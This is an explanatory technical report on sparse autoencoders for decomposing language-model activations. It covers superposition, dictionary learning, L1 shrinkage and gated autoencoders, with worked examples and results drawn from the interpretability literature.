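# Sparse autoencoders for decomposing neural network activations

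## Activations, superposition and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. Each state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the autoencoder rewrites as a sum of a few directions from a learned collection that may contain millions. Researchers hope that each direction represents one thing a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained network's computation produce its behaviour. It combines a hypothesis about how networks store information with sparse coding, a family of algorithms that neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers have developed since the 1990s.

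### What an activation is and where it sits

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors for each token at each layer. An activation is the vector for one token at one place in the network, called the activation site.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout of a transformer. The model first turns each token into a starting vector, the embedding. A stack of blocks follows, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Both layers take their input from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This layout makes some sites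 natural to study, and researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, from an attention layer's output, or from an MLP layer.

The residual stream is more crowded than an MLP layer. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

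The sites also differ in whether their coordinates mean anything. Inside an MLP layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the coordinates, which researchers call neurons, a special set of axes. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical outputs. What a single coordinate of the residual stream responds to therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

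### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The obvious way to study an MLP layer is to look at the inputs on which each neuron is active, which sometimes works but often fails. It works for many neurons in the early layers of the vision model InceptionV1, which respond to curves at a particular angle and to little else. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

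Several mechanisms could produce the polysemanticity observed in neurons. The simplest is a rotation, which *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions and sets aside. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two properties, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, even though the layer has a dimension for each property, and a 45-degree rotation separates the two completely.

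Training can also favour mixed neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that directions could not overlap, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, at an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, at a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

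A different explanation motivated sparse autoencoders, namely that the network may represent more properties than it has neurons. This idea depends on an assumption about what it means to represent a property.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In this report, a feature is a property that the model itself is supposed to represent. It is hard to define the term more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as any function of the input, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered properties that humans understand, but this would exclude an unfamiliar chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered. They provisionally settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

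The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present to degree sᵢ, the activation is the sum s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … . The activation has to be linear in the sᵢ, but the sᵢ can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give a reason to expect linear representation: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

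The best-known evidence for linear representation comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on tests of such analogies but below 30% on a larger benchmark. They also describe a model that learned the board game Othello from move sequences. Researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to distinguish "black" from "white", but these reached only 62–75% accuracy. Later probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

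That case makes the linear representation hypothesis hard to refute, since a failure can always mean that someone chose the wrong features. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and a recurrent network encoded token position in concentric shells. The weak form is nearly impossible to falsify, so the survey treats a claim of linearity as well defined only for a stated model, site, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

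Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value, up to a small error. A feature's probe can differ from its direction. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both values exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns one set of weights to detect features and another for the directions along which the network stores them.

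### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

Superposition causes interference between features. When one feature is present, every probe that is not exactly perpendicular to its direction gives a nonzero reading. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then present together. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU can remove much of the remaining noise.

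Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but the team called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Researchers still dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real neurons superposition explains.

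The number of dimensions a network needs to represent its features depends on how those features are read back. Suppose that m features exist and at most k are active at once. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough with a nonlinear decoding algorithm. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. In both cases, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, but doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples them for linear probes. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the probe hardly reduces the number of dimensions it needs.

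### The dictionary learning problem

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. Write x for an activation with d entries. Dictionary learning looks for a vector b, a matrix D with n columns of unit length, and for every x a code z with n entries, such that

x ≈ b + Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero and n larger than d.

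The columns of D form the dictionary. Each column, together with its entry in z, is a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes that latents and features correspond.

Without a sparsity requirement, the problem has no unique solution. When D has more columns than x has dimensions, infinitely many codes give the same x. The dictionary isn't unique either, because multiplying D by any invertible matrix M and every code by the inverse of M leaves all reconstructions unchanged.

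Three directions in the plane are enough to see what sparsity settles. Let

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. Take x = d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2), with b = 0. The code (1, 1, 0) reproduces x, and so does every other code of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), such as (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2). If negative entries are allowed, the sparsest code is (0, 0, −1), at t = −1, which uses only one direction because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. Otherwise the sparsest is (1, 1, 0), which uses two.

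The correct choice between the two depends on what produced x. If d₁ and d₂ stand for properties that are present or absent, and both are present, then "minus d₃" is shorter but wrong. Most sparse autoencoders require nonnegative codes, which suits features that have no meaningful opposite. In this small dictionary, the requirement also makes the sparsest code unique for every x, because any point in the plane lies in the wedge between two neighbouring directions.

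The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length columns is the largest absolute dot product between two different columns. For signed codes and general dictionaries, Donoho and Elad (2003) showed in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that a code that reproduces x exactly is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries.

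Suppose that two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same x. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero. But a set of columns can cancel only if it has at least 1 + 1/μ members, because when overlaps are small it takes many columns to offset one. A second code therefore cannot exist if k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. For the three directions in the plane, μ is 1/2 and this limit is 1.5, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with one nonzero entry. The guarantee cannot be extended to two nonzero entries here, because x = 2d₁ + d₂ has three different signed codes of that size, one for each pair of directions.

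At the scale of language models, the guarantee covers only very sparse codes. When a dictionary has far more columns than dimensions, μ cannot fall below about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this bound is 1/64, so even an ideal dictionary has a guarantee only up to about 32 active latents. A learned dictionary with two nearly parallel columns has μ close to 1 and no useful guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and typical codes often remain recoverable with many more active latents than it allows. Still, no theorem of this kind ensures that a dictionary trained on real activations has found the only sparse description of them.

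### Three measures of a code

Most comparisons between dictionaries rest on three numbers.

L0 is the number of nonzero entries in z, which is the number of latents active on a token. Papers usually report its average over many tokens.

Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction does not capture. It equals the sum of ‖x − x̂‖² over all tokens divided by the sum of ‖x − x̄‖², where x is a token's activation, x̂ = b + Dz is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the mean activation. It is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when x̂ = x̄ for every token.

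The directions in the plane show how these two measures work together. Suppose four tokens have the activations d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₁ + d₂. A crude encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and sets negative results to zero. For d₁ the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the code is (1, 0, 0), which is exact. The codes for d₂ and d₃ are also exact. For d₁ + d₂ the code is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right latents at half the right size and gives a squared error of 1/4. The total variance of the four points is 3.75, so the unexplained variance is 0.25/3.75, or 6.7%, at an average L0 of 1.25. An exact nonnegative code lowers the unexplained variance to 0 at the same L0. The signed code also reaches 0, with an L0 of only 1. It scores at least as well as the others on both measures, but it would misdescribe a token on which d₁ and d₂ were truly present.

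Unexplained variance also treats all directions in proportion to how much they vary, while a direction that varies little may matter a great deal to the model's output. Loss recovered addresses this. A language model's loss is the average negative log-probability that it assigns to the correct next token. One runs the model with x̂ in place of x, measures the loss, and places it on a scale between a damaged model and the intact one:

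loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_reconstruction) / (L_baseline − L_intact).

The baseline usually replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 8.0 with zeros, and 3.2 with the reconstructions. The loss recovered is then 4.8/5.0, or 96%. If the baseline uses the mean activation instead and its loss is 5.0, the same reconstructions score 1.8/2.0, or 90%. Percentages from papers with different baselines are therefore not comparable. Zeroing an important site also raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary can score 90% or more.

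### Sparse coding before 2023

Learning a dictionary from data became prominent through vision science. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field took small patches of natural photographs and searched for a set of patterns that could rebuild each patch using only a few patterns at a time. Although the procedure did not specify edges, it found localized, oriented edges and stripes, much like those to which simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond. The central argument for the approach is still that if data come from sparse causes, a search for sparse codes may find those causes.

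Their procedure alternated between finding codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes, as most later methods do. Finding codes is the harder step because exactly minimizing the number of nonzero entries is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Two kinds of shortcut became standard.

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, is a greedy algorithm that picks the column that correlates best with x, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the remainder. An orthogonal variant refits all chosen coefficients after every step. For x = d₁ + d₂, and requiring nonnegative coefficients, the orthogonal variant first picks d₁ with coefficient 1/2, then adds d₂ and refits both coefficients to get (1, 1, 0).

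The L1 relaxation replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which makes the problem convex and much easier to solve. Tropp's *Greed is Good* (2004) gives a condition under which both orthogonal matching pursuit and the L1 method recover the sparsest code. The coherence limit above is enough to satisfy this condition.

Iterative shrinkage is a common way to solve the L1 problem. It starts from z = 0. Each round computes the error x − Dz, moves z a small step in the direction Dᵀ(x − Dz) to reduce that error, and then moves every entry toward zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any that would cross it. This last step removes weak entries, but it also makes strong ones too small. If x = d₁ and the cost is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the entries, the code that minimizes the cost has a first entry of 0.9, while the true value is 1. Sparse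 autoencoders with an L1 penalty have the same bias, which is called shrinkage.

In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proposed K-SVD for the dictionary step. K-SVD updates the dictionary one column at a time. For each column, it takes the examples that use that column, subtracts the other columns' contributions, and replaces the column and its coefficients with the best single-direction fit to the remainder.

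All these methods solve a new optimization problem for each input. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun avoided this with LISTA, a network that approximates a small, fixed number of shrinkage rounds using matrices learned from data. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network then computes each new code in a single pass. Researchers call this amortized inference. The first round of shrinkage, started from zero, is a linear map of x followed by a threshold. If codes must be nonnegative, this is a linear layer with a bias and a ReLU, the form that sparse autoencoders later used for their encoder. Stopping after one round can be inaccurate. The crude encoder in the plane, for example, returned half the correct values when two latents were active together.

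Language researchers first applied sparse coding to word embeddings. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui et al., 2015) turned dense word vectors into longer, sparse ones whose coordinates people found easier to interpret. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (Arora et al., 2018) used K-SVD to write each word's vector as a combination of at most five out of about 2,000 directions. For an ambiguous word such as "tie", separate directions corresponded to clothing and drawn matches. The word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its meanings, which is a form of superposition.

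Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied sparse coding to transformers in 2021. They learned a dictionary for the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and found that latents active in the lower layers tended to distinguish senses of a word, while those in higher layers responded to patterns spanning longer stretches of text.

In December 2022, after the toy-model work on superposition, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on a sparse autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty. They trained it on synthetic data built from more known features than the data had dimensions. With a suitable penalty and dictionary size, it recovered the directions of those features. Their results on a small language model were more tentative.

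Bricken and colleagues adopted a similar design the following year, after trying several of the classical algorithms. They needed a method that could scale to 8 billion activations, and they worried that iterative methods might be too strong. A solver that works on each input for many rounds could extract structure from an activation that the network's next layer, with one linear map and one nonlinearity, can't access.

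## The ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty

The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues adopted has two layers. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

Each latent has one row of the matrix W, one entry of the bias c, and one column of the dictionary D. The encoder computes a latent's value by taking the dot product of the latent's row with x − b, adding the latent's entry of c, and applying the ReLU. The decoder then multiplies the latent's column by this value and adds the result to the reconstruction.

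### What the weights and biases do

The bias b represents a typical activation, so the latents only need to describe departures from it. Bricken and colleagues initialized b at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. Subtracting b in the encoder is mathematically redundant, because W(x − b) + c equals Wx + (c − Wb), and a different c would have the same effect. However, they found that the subtraction improved training in toy problems.

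The bias c sets the threshold for each latent. A latent with a bias of −0.5 stays at zero until its dot product exceeds 0.5, which screens out small dot products caused by interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that these biases were always negative in practice.

The two 2023 teams made different choices about whether a latent should have separate directions for detection and reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, making W the transpose of D. This halves the memory needed for the weight matrices and gives each latent a single direction. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ.

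Separate encoder weights can give more accurate codes than tied weights. For the three directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), the tied encoder without biases returned (1/2, 1/2, 0) for d₁ + d₂, half the correct values. Suppose instead that the encoder's first row is (1, 1/√3), its second is (0, 2/√3), its third is still d₃, and all biases are zero. The codes for d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₁ + d₂ are then all exact. The first row is perpendicular to d₂, so adding d₂ to the input no longer changes the first latent, but the row now points 30 degrees away from d₁.

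Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder columns in their trained dictionaries had encoder rows that pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

### The case for a weak encoder

The improved encoder still fails on d₁ + d₃, for which it returns (0, 0, 1/2). No choice of weights and biases can make it encode every pair correctly. For the first latent to equal 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, its encoder row would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃. The only such vector in the plane is the zero vector, which would give the latent the same value on every input. A solver that searches for the sparsest nonnegative code encodes every pair correctly.

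Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage because they worried that a stronger solver could recover structure that the model itself cannot use. The encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should recover about as much from superposition as the model can.

The argument has a gap because most models have many layers after the activation site and could extract in several steps what one step cannot. It also assumes that training finds an encoder close to the best of its kind. A later section covers experiments that test the argument with stronger encoders.

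### The loss and the scale of a latent

Training minimizes the average over all activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The penalty is a substitute for L0, the number of nonzero activations in the code, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly because a count changes in jumps. Raising the coefficient λ makes the activations smaller but increases the reconstruction error.

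Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) give a sense of the exchange. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, the results were:

| λ | L0 | Normalized squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |

These numbers don't determine a correct λ. Cunningham and colleagues plotted error against L0 for many values of λ and found a smooth curve with no kink, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition. Values of λ from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the scale of the activations and on whether the squared error is summed or averaged over coordinates.

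As written, the loss can fall without the code becoming any sparser. Suppose a latent has the value 2 and a decoder column of length 1. Dividing its encoder row and bias by 100 and multiplying its column by 100 leaves every reconstruction the same, and the latent fires on the same tokens, but its penalty falls from 2λ to 0.02λ. Training could shrink all the values this way until the penalty hardly mattered. Before sparse autoencoders were used on language models, *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) mentioned the same scale ambiguity and avoided it by giving the decoder weights unit length.

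Both 2023 teams held the decoder columns at a fixed length. A gradient step changes a column's length, so the training code must reset it afterwards. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by also removing the part of the gradient that points along the column before each step.

The other fix does not constrain the lengths of the decoder columns. It penalizes each latent by its value times the length of its column, so the penalty becomes λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. In the example, the penalty is 2λ both before and after the rescaling, since 2 × 1 = 0.02 × 100. Anthropic introduced this version in April 2024 and considered it the most important change to its earlier training method. After training, one can multiply each encoder row and its bias by the length of the matching decoder column, then divide the column by that length. This gives unit columns and identical reconstructions. *Scaling Monosemanticity*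 (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the same penalty for dictionaries of up to 34 million latents.

### Decomposing a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens, then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activations. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 of which were dead.

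In a model this small, the steps between the MLP layer and the output are all nearly linear, so one can calculate which next tokens a latent's direction makes more likely. This is hard to do in larger models. The autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on these effects, so if they fit the text on which the latent activates, that is evidence that the model uses the direction.

The main example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires. The Arabic script latent's direction makes Arabic characters more likely as next tokens, and setting the latent to zero worsened the model's predictions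 of them. No single neuron is equivalent to the latent. Its direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team compared this latent and three others with simple scores based on the characters in the text. The correlations were 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The base64 correlation was the lowest partly because its crude score also counted hexadecimal strings, which had their own latent. The team chose all four cases because they are easy to check, so the results are weak evidence about the typical latent.

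One author scored 412 ranges of activation values from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which was which. The scores, on a scale up to 14, measured how well one explanation fitted both the text and the effects on the output. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Sampling the whole range of values made this a harder test than the usual look at the strongest examples, where many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning. However, the sample was small, and the only rater was a member of the team.

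Latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test. The language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron and used it to predict which tokens that latent or neuron should promote. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

As a control for these tests, the team shuffled the entries of the transformer's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. When Claude predicted where latents would fire, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's latents each fired on a single token, which makes them trivial to describe. When Claude predicted which tokens the latents promoted, its accuracy fell to chance for the shuffled model. A good description of where a latent fires is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects anything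 the model has learned, and its effects on the output are much better evidence.

There is some evidence that the latents are reproducible. The dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, also had an Arabic latent, and its values correlated at 0.91 with those of the first Arabic latent. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

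The autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the MLP layer, and one with 131,072 latents and a low L1 penalty recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that this baseline makes the method look better than it is, since a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

### Residual streams and the indirect object task

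Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out a few weeks earlier, studied models with more than one layer. They trained tied autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, using 5 to 50 million activations. One run took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

They measured interpretability with a procedure OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's value on each token of other passages, half chosen because they activate the latent strongly and half chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

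In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored well above four other sets of directions: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, the directions of greatest variance from principal component analysis (PCA), and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for values whose distribution is far from a bell curve. The advantage shrank in later layers. The latents only matched ICA in the fifth of six layers and barely improved on the alternatives in the last. Allowing only a few PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token removed little of the difference, so sparsity alone did not explain it.

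The scores were modest in absolute terms. Among the first five latents listed for one early layer, the highest score was 0.57, for a latent that fired on the number 5 and more weakly on names. The lowest was −0.11, for one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

A further experiment tested whether latents can isolate the cause of a behaviour. In the indirect object task, a model completes a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the codes z̄. They then ran it on the original sentence and changed the residual stream at every token to

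x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ,

where the sum covers a chosen set of latents. The formula adds only differences, so the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in place. A search procedure ordered the latents by how much each one moved the output toward that for the "Vanessa" sentence.

Patching latents brought the output as close to the target as patching PCA directions did, with fewer and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well, so even patching all their latents left a larger difference from the target. These results come from 50 sentences for one simple task.

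Poor reconstruction was the main weakness of the early dictionaries. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40. The L1 penalty contributes to such errors.

### Shrinkage

Take a single latent with a unit-length column, and an activation that contains this direction with a true value of a. If the latent reports f, the loss is

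(a − f)² + λf.

The derivative of the loss (a − f)² + λf with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, this gives f = 2.5. The squared error then adds 0.25 to the loss and the penalty adds 2.5, for a total of 2.75, while the correct value, f = 3, would give a loss of 3. If a is at most λ/2, any positive f raises the loss, so f is zero. With λ = 1, this happens to a true value of 0.4.

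The penalty takes the same amount off the value of each latent that is active on its own, so small values lose the largest fraction. If that amount is 0.5, a true value of 3 loses a sixth and a true value of 1 loses half. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the second example. The amount changes when the columns of active latents are not orthogonal. If two latents are active and their columns have dot product μ, each loses λ/(2(1 + μ)), as long as both remain positive. For d₁ and d₂ in the plane, μ is −1/2, so each loses λ, twice what a latent loses on its own.

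Statisticians know this shrinkage from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Robert Tibshirani with first describing it in 1996. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) measured it in sparse autoencoders with 2,048 latents, trained on activations from Pythia-70M. At every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

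They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, and retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each latent. This brought the lengths up to 92% or more, but reduced the squared error by only 9% and the rise in perplexity by 24%. In the one-latent formula, the loss does not depend on how often a latent fires, but in the real dictionaries the correction did vary with frequency.

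Scaling factors cannot fully undo the L1 penalty's shrinkage, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from large and small values. With λ = 1, true values of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.5, and restoring them would take different factors, 1.2 and 2. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) instead refitted each value separately in a toy network with known features, keeping the set of active latents fixed. This raised the values by 22.5% and closed 91% of the dictionary's reconstruction gap.

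Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the penalty acts throughout training, so it can also distort the encoder and decoder directions. Even a perfect rescaling of the values afterward would not correct those directions. Anthropic's researchers later reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, a significant benefit from switching to gated or TopK autoencoders, which do not penalize a latent for the value it contributes to the reconstruction.

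## Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders: separating detection from magnitude

A latent's value indicates whether the latent is present on a token and, if so, how strongly. A ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty determines both with the same weights and bias, which causes two problems. The penalty is meant to keep most latents off, but it also shrinks the values of those that are on. The negative bias that filters out interference also lowers the values of all the latents that stay on.

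Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a hypothetical latent to illustrate the problem with the bias. When the latent's property is absent, interference makes the encoder's dot product vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the property is present, the dot product varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the encoder should output the dot product unchanged. A ReLU that starts at 0 does this, but it also fires on half of the tokens where the property is absent.

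Starting the ReLU at 1 cuts these false alarms to 16%, but it also subtracts 1 from every dot product above 1, so a dot product of 2 gives an output of 1. Doubling the output fixes this case but distorts others, since 1.5 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 4. A function that returns 0 for inputs up to 1 and leaves larger inputs unchanged keeps the false alarms at 16% without distorting the output. The team did not check whether real latents follow this pattern.

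### Two encoder paths

The gated autoencoder gives each latent a gate, which decides whether it is active, and a separate magnitude path, which sets its value. For a latent with encoder row w, the two paths compute

g = w·(x − b) + c

u = eʳ w·(x − b) + c′

The latent's value is ReLU(u) if g is positive, and 0 otherwise. The decoder is the same as before.

In the most general design, the magnitude path would have its own encoder row. This would increase the autoencoder's parameters by half, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues made both paths share the row w. The magnitude path rescales w by a learned positive factor eʳ and has its own bias c′, which adds two parameters per latent.

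With shared rows, the gate reduces to a threshold on u. Solving the equation for u gives w·(x − b) = e⁻ʳ(u − c′), and putting this into the equation for g shows that g is positive exactly when

u > θ, where θ = c′ − eʳc.

The latent therefore outputs ReLU(u) when u is above θ and 0 when it is below. If θ is positive, this is a ReLU with a jump from 0 to θ at the threshold. With r = 0, c = −1 and c′ = 0, the threshold is 1, and this is the function that suited the invented latent.

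### Training the gate

The natural loss for this design would be the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of open gates. But this count, like L0, changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, which trains the magnitudes and the dictionary. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which does have a gradient and pushes gates to close. Neither term trains a gate's bias to open the gate when it should, so the third term trains the gate values to reconstruct the activation as well. This reconstruction, x̂_gate, uses ReLU(gᵢ) in place of the latents' values.

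The penalty shrinks the gate values, and a decoder trained on them would adapt to the shrinkage. The third loss term therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradients update only the encoder.

If a latent has a true value of 3 and λ = 4, the gate value that minimizes (3 − g)² + 4g is 1. An L1 autoencoder would output 1 for this latent. A gated autoencoder uses the 1 only to open the gate, and its magnitude path can output 3. A latent with a true value below λ/2 = 2 stays off. The penalty thus determines the threshold but no longer reduces the values above it.

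The separation is incomplete because the penalty still acts on the encoder rows that the two paths share. However, giving each path its own rows made results slightly worse on a one-layer model. Unfreezing the decoder copy also made results worse, and removing the factor eʳ made them slightly worse.

### How much gating helps

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. The gated autoencoder's extra reconstruction increases the compute per training step by up to 50%, so they gave the ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents, usually 196,608 rather than 131,072.

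At many sites, gated dictionaries needed about half the L0 to recover the same share of the loss. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a gated dictionary with an L0 of 12.3 recovered about 97.1% of the loss, while a ReLU dictionary needed an L0 of 27.8 to match it. Gating also nearly eliminated shrinkage. The ReLU dictionary's reconstructions were 12% too small, compared with 0.3% for the gated dictionary's.

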